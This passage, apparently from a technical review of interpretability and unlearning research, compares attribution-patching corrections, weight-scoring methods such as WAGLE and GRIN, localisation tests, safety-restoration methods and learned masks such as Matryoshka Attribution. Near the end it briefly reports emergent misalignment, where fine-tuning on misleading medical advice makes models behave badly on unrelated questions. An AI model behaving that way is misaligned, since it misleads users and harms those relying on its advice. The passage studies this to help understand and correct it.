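*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested a similar change in Qwen2.5-1.5B by scaling down the residual stream at one token and one layer while the model solved arithmetic word problems. Among the places with the largest effects, the median ratio of the actual change to the first-order prediction was within about 10% of 1. This is encouraging, but overestimates and underestimates can balance in a median, so individual predictions may have been much worse. The test also used only eight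 solutions.

Zhang and Wang also replaced activations with those from a prompt about a different subject, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. This isolates the fact better than a random token does. One correction reduced the average error across all heads by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M. They did not report the error for the top five heads in this test, so the results don't show whether the correction works better on those heads when the replacement is more natural.

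### Learning from a few exact measurements

Errors that follow a pattern can be corrected without calculating any curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which measures a few components by activation patching and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the other components.

For a single prompt, Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements in each layer. It spreads 64 of them across components with high and low estimates and takes the median error. It uses the other 192 to measure the components with the largest estimates, then adds the median error to the estimate for every component it has not measured. This helps when most errors have the same sign. In about half of the cases in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign.

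The table shows results for factual prompts on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. The error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Measuring only the largest estimates | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.76% | 169 |
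| Guided-AP | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0% | 53 |

The five-step correction took three times as long as measuring every neuron exactly, so Hessian corrections do not always save time, even though they take fewer passes in theory. The original errors were also small, as they were for neurons after the activation function in Zhang and Wang's tests.

Across three tasks on Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure the effects with the largest estimates. The reduction was 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. Some of the improvement came from correcting rounding errors. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference effects with a more precise final step, the reduction on Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%.

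Guided-AP can also estimate each component's usual error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts for each task, then corrected the average estimates for 100 new prompts. On factual completion, the correction reduced the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although it was applied to only 13% to 18% of the heads. Estimating the average effects directly from the same measurements gave errors 6 to 15 times as large.

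This is the most promising result for concept attribution, which also averages over many prompts. But the method made the average estimates for Qwen2.5-7B 52% worse on the name task. It had mostly measured heads on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical. Where the correction did help, it would save time overall only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts, because of the initial measurements. For shorter analyses, it is better to spend the time measuring the largest effects directly.

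### Applying the corrections to weights

GradDrop would be the easiest correction to adapt to weights, since each backward pass with a blocked layer already gives a gradient for every weight. But it would lose each component's sign. The softmax correction is practical for a whole row of query or key weights, but applying it to single weights would mean recomputing attention for each one.

The second-order estimate of how much J falls when weight i alone becomes zero is

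wᵢgᵢ − ½wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ

where H now holds second derivatives with respect to the weights. The difficulty is finding Hᵢᵢ for billions of weights. Multiplying H by the full list of weights takes one extra backward pass, but the result for weight i also includes its interactions with every other weight.

Random sign changes make these interactions cancel on average but leave noise. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on attention heads in Qwen3-8B. For the median head, the interactions that cause the noise were 5.8 times as large as the head's own curvature when the test included 32 heads, and 77 times as large when it included all 1,152. With all 1,152 heads, reducing the noise on one prompt to the size of the curvature would take about 6,000 random trials. The problem could be much worse with billions of weights.

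If the set of weights to remove is already known, no correction is needed, because setting them to zero and running the model once on each prompt gives the exact change in J. A correction is useful only for choosing which weights to remove.

In *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) pruned image classifiers, including a vision transformer, using a weight-level score that includes the interactions. To check the scores, they added them up for each neuron in ResNet-32 and compared the ranking within each layer with the measured effects of removing neurons. The correlation was 0.44 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.29 for first-order scores, but on CIFAR-10 the two were almost equal, at 0.42 and 0.41.

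When pruning single weights, Sun and colleagues also added each weight's size to its score, because some gradients were zero. After they removed half the weights of ResNet-50 using this score, its accuracy on ImageNet was 73.4%, compared with 70.7% when they ranked weights by size alone and 0.1% with first-order scores. Most of the advantage over first-order scores may therefore come from the size of the weights rather than the second derivatives.

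Guided-AP would need exact measurements of the effect of zeroing a few hundred weights. The effect of a single weight may be too small to distinguish from rounding error, so small groups of weights would be easier to measure. The sample would also have to include enough high-scoring weights, because the median error of ordinary weights may not apply to them.

No published test seems to compare any of these corrections with the measured effects of zeroing single weights in a language model. Datta and colleagues used uncorrected scores in models with up to 12 billion weights, but their proof of accuracy covers only small proportional changes to the weights, and zeroing a weight changes it by 100%. The test suggested earlier for CAD, which compares predicted and actual falls in J for the highest-scoring weights, would also work here. Removing these weights in small groups would show the error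 in the individual scores, and removing them all together would show how much interactions add.

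## Do first-order weight scores help to edit language models?

Most methods that edit language models with first-order scores train the chosen weights further rather than setting them to zero. In controlled tests, training randomly chosen weights works about as well. The scores have helped more clearly in choosing which weights to repair when a model has lost some of its safety training.

So far, first-order weight scores have mainly been used for unlearning, which means removing some knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *SIMU* (2025) lists several earlier methods that used gradients to choose what to update. Most of them used models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, so it was unclear whether they would work on models that write text.

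### How WAGLE chooses weights

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, scored single weights in text-writing models with 7 billion weights. They start with a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which contains things the model should still know. Unlearning then means training the model to minimise

forget loss + λ · retain loss

The experiments used three forget losses. GradDiff rewards errors on the forget set, NPO treats the answers in the forget set as examples to avoid, and PO rewards replies such as "I don't know".

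WAGLE selects weights before this training begins:

1. Put a switch on each weight, as SNIP does, and ask how the forget loss would change if the switch moved slightly.
2. Assume that the model's weights then readjust to keep the retain loss as low as possible.
3. Estimate the readjustment from the gradient of the retain loss, assuming that this loss has the same curvature γ for every weight and no interactions between weights.
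4. Combine both effects into one score for each weight.
5. Rank the weights by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and select the top ones.

The score is

w·f − r·f/γ

where w is the weight, f is its gradient for the forget loss and r is its gradient for the retain loss. The first term is the ordinary first-order score, with the forget loss as J. The second is meant to account for damage to other abilities.

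Taken literally, step 2 lets a weight grow by a ninth to cancel the cut when a switch reduces it to 90% of its value. The formula doesn't account for this growth, so it is best to treat the score as a heuristic.

The choice of γ also determines what the score measures. For a weight of 0.02, the two terms are equally large when the gradient r is 0.02 × γ. Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁶ for two of their four tasks, which makes this threshold 2 × 10⁻⁸. Most gradients in a model of this size are probably larger, so the second term dominates and the weight's own value hardly matters. For the other two tasks, they set γ to 10⁴ and 10⁶, which raises the threshold to at least 200 and makes the score almost purely first-order.

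After selecting weights, WAGLE trains them on the combined loss and freezes the rest. It worked best when it selected 80% to 95% of the weights, so in practice its selection amounts to choosing which 5% to 20% to freeze. CAD-Erase, by comparison, changes about 0.1% of an image generator's weights.

### Results on unlearning benchmarks

Jia and colleagues compared WAGLE with random selection only on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. The model had to forget 10% of these authors. The table gives averages of several measures of forgetting and of remaining ability (utility), and higher is better for both. Wanda is a pruning score that multiplies a weight's size by the size of its input.

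| Weights trained | GradDiff, forgetting | GradDiff, utility | NPO, forgetting | NPO, utility | PO, forgetting | PO, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.516 | 0.812 | 0.958 | 0.562 | 0.723 | 0.889 |
| Random | 0.495 | 0.809 | 0.955 | 0.423 | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| Chosen by Wanda | 0.275 | 0.882 | 0.329 | 0.863 | 0.663 | 0.706 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.535 | 0.813 | 0.960 | 0.619 | 0.742 | 0.894 |

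WAGLE beat random selection in every column, but by less than 0.04 in every column except utility under NPO, where the gap was almost 0.2. About 70% of that gap comes from random selection doing worse than training all the weights.

WAGLE's largest gains were on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. With GradDiff, training all the weights cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, from 58.2% to 44.6%. Training only the weights that WAGLE selected left it at 55.3%, and the model also forgot slightly more. With NPO, the corresponding accuracies were 37.5% and 50.3%. However, freezing random weights might also have preserved accuracy, and this test had no random control.

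The other two tasks were forgetting the Harry Potter books and producing less toxic text. Compared with training all the weights, WAGLE reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the books from 0.074 to 0.043 and lowered toxicity. These are the tasks with a large γ, so they come closest to testing first-order scores, but they had no random control either. TOFU had one, but its γ was 10⁻⁶. The results therefore show that WAGLE can improve unlearning, but not that weight times gradient is the reason.

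On TOFU, WAGLE selected relatively few query and key weights and more value, attention-output and feed-forward weights. Unwanted knowledge may depend less on queries and keys, but saturated attention could also explain this selection, because it would shrink their gradients.

### Choosing weights by a ratio of gradients

Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, proposed a simpler score:

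|f| / (|r| + ε)

The constant ε, set at the 5th percentile of |r|, prevents division by values near zero. A high score means changing the weight affects the forget set much more than the retain set. The score doesn't include the weight's own value, so it measures sensitivity to a small change and doesn't estimate the effect of removing the weight.

Their full method, GRIN, adds random noise to the selected weights and then trains them. They add the noise because the model already fits both sets well, which leaves only small gradients for unlearning. They tried selecting 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the weights.

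The table shows how often the model's answers contained the correct key facts after unlearning on TOFU with PO. A good method scores low on the forgotten authors and high on the others.

| Weights trained | Forgotten authors (10% of all) | Other authors | Forgotten authors (5% of all) | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 87.0% | 1.6% | 86.6% |
| Random | 2.7% | 86.6% | 2.2% | 91.5% |
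| Chosen by WAGLE | 3.6% | 91.3% | 2.7% | 84.4% |
| Chosen by gradient ratio | 1.6% | 93.3% | 1.9% | 89.8% |
| GRIN (ratio and noise) | 1.5% | 93.3% | 3.0% | 91.5% |

The gradient ratio was clearly better than random selection when the model had to forget 10% of the authors, but not when it had to forget 5%. In the 5% test, GRIN and random selection have scores identical to three decimal places on all ten measures of remaining ability. That looks like a copying error, so GRIN's figures there are unreliable.

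On the cybersecurity questions, the advantage over random selection depended on the forget loss. With NPO, accuracy was 34% after random selection, compared with 28% for the gradient ratio and 26% for GRIN. With GradDiff, random selection and the gradient ratio both reached 26.1%, close to guessing, and their MMLU scores differed by only half a point.

The ratio gives higher scores to weights with a small retain gradient, while WAGLE's score on TOFU probably gives higher scores to weights with a large one, because r multiplies the dominant term. Since each method beat random selection in its own paper's main TOFU test, the exact choice of weights may not matter much.

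### A stricter comparison with random weights

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They trained only 10% of the value vectors, the weights that carry each feed-forward neuron's output back to the residual stream. They chose the vectors at random or with one of three localisation methods, including a version of WAGLE adapted to score whole vectors. They then measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention throughout training, because a method can look better if training stops at a convenient moment.

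Random selection gave the best trade-off in both models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.529 and WAGLE scored 0.525, a difference within the variation between random selections. In OLMo2-7B, the gap was much larger, with 0.582 for random selection and 0.517 for WAGLE. The test may be unfair to WAGLE, which was designed for single weights and worked best when it selected most of them. But if its scores identify where knowledge is stored, they should help most when only a few components can change.

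Perhaps the methods had simply found the wrong place. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They trained a model on the retain set.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the forget set by changing only those.
3. They made the model unlearn the forget set by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Knowing the right location made no significant difference across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of success, with every p-value above 0.3. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the others.

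### Does finding a location help to edit it?

Similar doubts arose earlier about editing facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined causal tracing, a form of activation patching. According to Jia and colleagues, it found that causal tracing could not precisely predict which layers were best to edit.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested whether localisation methods find memorised text. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of their work closest to the planted-knowledge test, in which they trained only chosen neurons to store particular passages and then compared those neurons with the ones each method identified. Chang and colleagues also found that attribution identified largely the same neurons for different memorised passages. A neuron that helps to recall many passages may score highly for each of them, but changing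 it would damage recall of them all.

One reply is that training and removal need different weights. Suppose J = w₁ + w₂, where w₁ = 2 holds the knowledge and w₂ = 0. Both gradients are 1, so the first-order scores are 2 and 0. Zeroing w₁ removes the knowledge and zeroing w₂ does nothing, as the scores predict. But training can also bring J to zero by changing only w₂, to −2. The two weights are equally good places to train because training depends on the gradient, not on the weight's current value.

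A first-order score therefore estimates the effect of removing a weight, which WAGLE does not do. This may explain why randomly chosen weights do well in unlearning, and it means that their success is not strong evidence that first-order scores predict the effect of removal poorly.

The example also suggests one reason location might still matter. If training only sets w₂ to −2, the knowledge remains in w₁, and any later training that moves w₂ back towards zero will reveal it.

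### Does deleted knowledge come back?

Boglioni and colleagues tested this with the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers of invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and let training on each group change only its own random 5% of the weights, while training on ordinary text could change almost any weight. When they allowed each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorised too few profiles to be useful. The model then had to forget three groups and keep the other three.

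They compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, which trains only the weights that stored the unwanted groups. AlphaEdit rewrites feed-forward layers, MemFlex uses gradients to select parts of the network, and SimNPO is a version of NPO that can change any weight. The table shows the results for email addresses in a model with 1 billion weights. Location precision is the chance that ranking weights by the method's changes puts one that stored the unwanted data above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

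| Method | Forget set recalled | Retain set recalled | Location precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

Rephrasing the questions did not restore the answers. For every method, the share of each forgotten address that the model recalled changed by less than half a percentage point.

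In a harder test, Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models further, to answer questions about other people, then asked 200 times for each address the edits were meant to remove. The models edited with MemFlex and AlphaEdit revealed many addresses, those edited with SimNPO fewer, and those edited with OracleGrad the fewest. However, SimNPO and OracleGrad protected phone and licence numbers equally well. SimNPO also did more damage elsewhere, lowering MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points in a model with 7 billion weights, while OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5.

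Boglioni and colleagues conclude that editing the right weights makes unlearning more durable. Their evidence is limited because OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its training objective as well as its choice of weights. Running OracleGrad's objective on an equally large random set of weights would separate the effects of these two differences. Lee and colleagues included such a control but did not report whether the knowledge returned after further training. Both findings could therefore be right, because the choice of weights could have some effect on how long forgetting lasts but little effect on how much a model appears to forget.

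*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also found that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it. In two open language models, the researchers identified hundreds of weight vectors that each encode a concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

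Neither study tested first-order scores. Boglioni and colleagues have released their models and the locations of the planted data, so researchers could compute every weight's score on the forget set and check whether the weights that stored the data rank higher than the rest.

### Restoring safety training

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the effect of this training can depend heavily on small sets of weights. Fine-tuning a model for a new task, or pruning it to save memory, can accidentally weaken its refusals. Two methods use SNIP-type scores to choose what to repair.

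*NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) repairs fine-tuned models. It first creates a safer reference copy of the model by moving the weights further in the direction that safety training moved them. It then finds the layers where important weights have drifted furthest from the reference and copies the reference values into them. The repair itself needs no training.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using data in which 5% of the examples were harmful, and compared ways of choosing the weights to restore:

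| Weights restored | Harmful responses | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| Random | 46.1% | 95.8% |
| Chosen by Wanda | 31.4% | 95.8% |
| Chosen by SNIP | 30.1% | 96.0% |
| Chosen by NLSR's own score | 20.4% | 96.2% |

This is better evidence for first-order scores than the unlearning results, because there is no later training to compensate for a poor choice of weights. Restoring the weights chosen by SNIP reduced harmful responses by 26.5 points, compared with 10.5 for random weights. But Wanda did almost as well without gradients and took a third of the time. NLSR's own score, which also uses no gradients, did best. So the gradient added little to the information in the sizes of weights and activations.

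Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, repair pruned models that take both images and text. In the attention heads that matter most for safety, they restore deleted weights that matter for refusing harmful requests and also have some value for ordinary tasks. In one experiment, they used SNIP scores for both the pruning and the repair of Qwen2.5-VL. Pruning half the weights raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 1.9% to 6.4%, and the repair lowered it to 4.2%. The repair restored about 15 of every million deleted weights, recovered almost half of the lost safety, and did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Versions based on Wanda and another pruning score, SparseGPT, recovered 27% and 34% of the lost safety after pruning with those scores. Each version started from a differently pruned model, so these figures can't be used to rank the scores.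 The comparison also lacks a control that restores random weights.

### When is zeroing enough?

CAD's results for objects show that zeroing can be enough in image generators. Zeroing alone also made CLIP resistant to misleading written words, although Shah and colleagues used regression to choose what to remove.

No comparable success seems to exist for a language model that writes text. Datta and colleagues zeroed weights with extreme first-order scores and quickly destroyed general abilities, but they were not trying to isolate a single piece of knowledge. Hong and colleagues came closest, but they disabled whole vectors rather than scattered weights. In WAGLE and GRIN, most of the effect comes from training.

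Zeroing is not necessarily more permanent than training, since attacks on image generators edited with CAD often brought the erased objects back.

A useful experiment would edit the same facts in four copies of a language model, by either zeroing or training an equal number of weights chosen by first-order score or at random. If the scores identify the weights the model depends on, zeroing high-scoring weights should work much better than zeroing random ones, even if training the two sets works almost equally well. Training all four edited models on unrelated text would then show which edits last.

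## Do learned masks find important weights that gradients miss?

Learned masks can find sets of components that gradients rank badly, because they test components together and correct their scores over many steps. The strongest evidence is for Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues released in September 2026. It leads the main benchmark by a wide margin, but much of that lead depends on the benchmark's scoring criteria. Gradients averaged along a path do about as well at finding small sets that keep the right answer.

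### Training the switches

Mask learning puts a switch between 0 and 1 on each component and trains the switches by gradient descent, while the model's weights stay fixed. At 1 the component works normally. At 0 a replacement takes over, such as zero or the component's value on another prompt. Training usually minimises

task loss + λ · (number of components switched on)

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) lists several earlier methods that learn a switch for every weight. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so these methods train a smooth substitute. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), for instance, passes a learned number through a sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and converts the result to on or off at the end.

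The penalty λ is hard to set. If it is too small, nearly everything stays on, and if it is too large, the model can no longer do the task. Each value of λ produces a set of only one size, so comparing sizes takes a separate training run for each. The method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) kept too many connections until the researchers added a second set of switches that could remove all of a component's connections at once.

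Learned masks can outperform gradient attribution when they are carefully tuned. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes 32 rounds of tuning, with eight pruning runs in each, for every combination of model and task. The first rounds gave poor results, but by the end the learned masks found much smaller circuits than gradient attribution did at every level of task loss.

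### How Matryoshka Attribution works

Matryoshka Attribution has no penalty. It learns one score per component, and the ranking by score supplies a set of every size. Each smaller set lies inside the larger ones, like a Russian doll. Training goes as follows:

1. Set all scores to zero.
2. Pick a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and a pair of prompts with different answers.
3. Convert each score sᵢ into a switch mᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ is the sigmoid, and choose c so that the switches add up to k.
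4. Run the model on the first prompt, replacing each component's output with mᵢ times its own value plus (1 − mᵢ) times its value on the second prompt.
5. Adjust the scores so that the model holds on to its answer to the first prompt.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their switches are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises the value of every switch but never changes their order.

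The method assumes that the best small set is part of the best large one. To test this, Arora and colleagues trained separate masks of different sizes with two ordinary methods: DBM, which uses sigmoid switches, and Node Pruning, which adapts edge pruning to whole components. On average, a larger set contained 97% of a smaller one with DBM and 90% with Node Pruning, so the assumption does little harm on these tasks.

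### The link to gradient scores

The gradient of the loss with respect to one score is

mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) · (Gᵢ − Ḡ)

where Gᵢ is the first-order score of component i for this loss and Ḡ is a weighted average of these scores over all components. The first factor is largest for a half-open switch, so training concentrates on components near the current cut-off.

At the first step all the scores are equal, and every switch stands at t = k/N, where N is the number of components. The gradient is then an ordinary first-order score, computed in a partly replaced model and measured relative to the average. Arora and colleagues proved that, with plain gradient descent and many components, the expected first step is proportional to

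∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) · (Gᵢ(t) − average G(t)) dt

This is integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path and the average subtracted.

Even this first step can correct for a flat gradient. In the earlier example of min(1, w) with w = 4, the first-order score was 0, although removing the weight lowers J by 1. A second weight that contributes 0.5 to J, in proportion to its size, would have a first-order score of 0.5 and rank higher despite being less important. The weighted average along the path gives the first weight 0.625 and the second 0.5, which ranks them correctly.

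In later steps the switches' values diverge, so the gradient measures what a component adds when the high-ranking components are mostly present and the low-ranking ones are mostly gone. A gradient taken in the intact model can't measure this.

### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Integrated gradients has a known weakness that Matryoshka might share. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that, like integrated gradients, are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. It is linear if it scores each feature by that feature's function alone whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature.

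They proved that such scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how the output responds to small changes in a feature. The proof covers any class of models that can represent many piecewise linear functions, which includes most neural networks. It concerns the worst case, so the scores may still be useful in some cases.

The problem appears even with a single feature x, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 4. Suppose one function rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this range, while another rises from 0 to 2 at x = 3 and falls back to 1 at x = 4. A complete method must give x a score of 1 in both cases, yet a small increase in x from 4 raises the first function and lowers the second.

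The gradient distinguishes these two functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues argue that it is often more reliable for such local questions. But ablation is a large change, and setting x to zero lowers both functions by exactly 1, as the score predicts. The theorem is therefore a reason not to use integrated gradients to measure local sensitivity, but it has little bearing on how well they predict the effects of removals. Interactions are a more relevant problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for separate features fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated.

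Arora and colleagues reply that Matryoshka is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the switches unchanged, so the sum of the scores is arbitrary. If a model has only one component, the budget alone determines that component's switch, so its score stays at zero. This reply shows that the theorem does not cover Matryoshka, but not that Matryoshka's scores are accurate.

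Their second reply is stronger. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended defining the task precisely and querying the model directly, and Matryoshka trains directly on the task it has to perform, which is choosing which components to keep. However, its scores have no natural zero. A negative score means only that a component ranks low, so finding components that lower J requires adding them back and measuring the change.

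### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

This benchmark tests how well a method finds the components that a language model needs for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its four models, which range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt has a counterpart with a different answer.

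The method ranks the components. The benchmark keeps the top share of them, starting at 0.1%, and gives all the others their values from the counterpart. Let m be the logit difference between the correct answer and the counterpart's. Then

faithfulness = (m with the kept set − m with nothing kept) / (m in the full model − m with nothing kept)

If m is 4 in the full model, −4 with nothing kept and 2 with the kept set, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept. A second score, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

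In the 2025 competition, the highest CPR scores generally came from averaging three gradient methods with edge pruning that started from gradient scores. For GPT-2 on the name task, this combination scored 2.43, while the best single gradient method scored 1.85. Gradients and learned masks can therefore complement each other.

### What does a score of 5.6 mean?

Matryoshka ranked first on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across models and tasks.

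A faithfulness of 1 means that the kept set favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, so an average of 5.6 means that the kept sets favour it far more strongly. This is largely because they leave out components that push towards the other answer, much as CAD-Amplify strengthened a concept by deleting negative components. Being able to strengthen a behaviour is useful, but a set that exaggerates it is not a better explanation of how the full model produces it.

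Arora and colleagues criticise the metric themselves. Since faithfulness has no upper limit, very high values at some sizes can offset failures at others. Large sets also dominate the area. Sets with up to a tenth of the components cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis, while a random ranking scores about 0.25 from the range between half the components and all of them. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out a different weakness in CMD, which penalises a method that correctly finds strong negative components and includes them in the circuit.

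They therefore added a measure called compactness, the share of prompts on which the kept set still gives the right answer the higher score, averaged over set sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small sets count. For heads and blocks, the table gives averages over the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task. For neurons, it gives averages over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B.

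| Method | CPR, heads and blocks | Compactness, heads and blocks | CPR, neurons | Compactness, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order score | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Node Pruning | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| DBM | 1.48 | 0.31 | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.22 | 0.56 |

Matryoshka is far ahead on CPR and roughly level with integrated gradients on compactness. Choosing small budgets more often during training raised its compactness for neurons to 0.62 but lowered its CPR to 3.90.

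The trade-off was sharper for circuits made of connections between components, the type behind the leaderboard score. On validation data, Matryoshka had a CPR of 6.59, against 1.59 for expected gradients, a randomised version of integrated gradients. But expected gradients had the better compactness, at 0.94 against 0.83, so it would have better suited someone who wanted the fewest connections that preserve the right answer. A version of Matryoshka that favoured small budgets and used plain gradient descent closed the gap in compactness and still reached a CPR of 5.89.

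Two further experiments help explain Matryoshka's lead in CPR. With learning switched off, Matryoshka scored 1.33 for heads and blocks, almost the same as expected gradients, and its compactness barely changed. So the lead comes from the repeated updates. The lead also depends on the objective. When the researchers trained Matryoshka to match the full model's predictions instead of maximising the logit difference, its average CPR on a set of ten tasks fell from 1.67 to 0.98, while compactness stayed at 0.52. But the gradient methods in the main comparison also used the logit difference, so Matryoshka was still better at optimising the same quantity.

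### Where do the rankings disagree?

The single gradient did badly for heads and blocks but much better for neurons. The contrast is clearest on four arithmetic tasks in the same model, where the gradient's CPR for heads and blocks was 0.14 on each task, slightly worse than a random ranking. For neurons it scored between 1.00 and 1.60, at least as well as integrated gradients. This fits Kramár and colleagues' expectation that gradients would work better for smaller components, which is encouraging for single weights. However, a path average found more compact sets of neurons.

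The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka did but ranked feed-forward blocks differently. A feed-forward block is so large that replacing it takes the model far from the point where the gradient was accurate. Stronger methods, including expected gradients and directly replacing one component at a time, agreed with Matryoshka on both heads and blocks.

In GPT-2 small, Matryoshka and the other mask methods gave attention head 6 of layer 9 a high score on the name task, while integrated gradients and even direct replacement ranked it among the lowest of the model's 157 components. Earlier work had included the head in the circuit for this task. The head may matter most when other components are missing, which would explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this. AttnLRP, a gradient method with modified rules for passing credit through attention, also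 scored the head highly, so finding it did not require a learned mask.

Learned masks can also miss important neurons that gradients find. Earlier experiments had identified neurons in one layer of Llama that are important for four arithmetic tasks. Integrated gradients ranked these neurons highly, while DBM and Node Pruning did no better than chance. Matryoshka did at least as well as integrated gradients with some settings and no better than chance with others.

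The important setting was ε, a small constant in Adam, a common training algorithm that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. When ε is tiny, the first update depends only on the gradient's sign, so a slightly useful neuron gains as much as an essential one. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² restored the difference between them.

Nearly all these tests replaced activations with values from another prompt. When Arora and colleagues instead set activations to zero, as CAD does with weights, Matryoshka still performed well, but expected gradients performed much worse than before and much worse than AttnLRP. Methods that look equivalent under one kind of ablation can therefore differ under another. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also reports that small changes in how researchers ablate a circuit often change its faithfulness considerably.

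### Replacing weights with earlier values

The same algorithm can score weights, given two checkpoints, or saved versions, of one model, such as those from before and after fine-tuning. Each switch controls how far a row of weights moves from one version to the other:

w = w_A + m · (w_B − w_A)

The training signal can come from a judge that rates whole answers. At each step, the algorithm mixes the two checkpoints according to the current switches and samples several answers to each prompt. It then adjusts the switches' scores to make the answers rated above average more likely. Because this is reinforcement learning, the judge doesn't have to be differentiable. In one case study, a small share of the weight changes accounted for one trained behaviour.

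Zeroing a weight measures everything that depends on it, while restoring its value from before fine-tuning measures only what fine-tuning added. Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight from 2.0 to 2.1 and J = 10w. Zeroing the weight lowers J by 21, and restoring its old value lowers J by 1. Restoring therefore gives no credit to a weight that stores a fact from the original training and has not changed since, however important that weight is.

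Restoring weights to their earlier values has clear advantages for studying fine-tuning. The change is usually smaller, so a first-order estimate should be more accurate, and the old values come from a working network, so there should be less spoofing. But restoring cannot answer CAD's question, because it cannot locate a concept that was already present in both checkpoints.

An appendix applies this version to emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as misleading medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Arora and colleagues also built harmless equivalents. In one, they trained models to answer French prompts in German, then checked whether the models also answered English prompts in German.

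These experiments used the ordinary training loss instead of a judge. Keeping 0.1% of the weight changes recovered nearly all of the improvement in loss on new examples, but less of it on the training examples. Less than 1% was enough to restore the trained behaviour, while its spread to other prompts usually needed more. In some cases, a tiny selection restored the trained behaviour with almost no spread. In others, such as Qwen 2.5 14B trained on medical advice, the two appeared together and this method could not separate them.

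### Two smaller tests

The language-model experiments scored rows of weights, but an experiment in another appendix scored single weights in a toy network. The network compresses 128 inputs into 16 numbers, from which it predicts 128 outputs. This creates 16,384 effective connections between inputs and outputs. At most an eighth of them correspond to real relationships in the data. The rest are interference caused by the compression.

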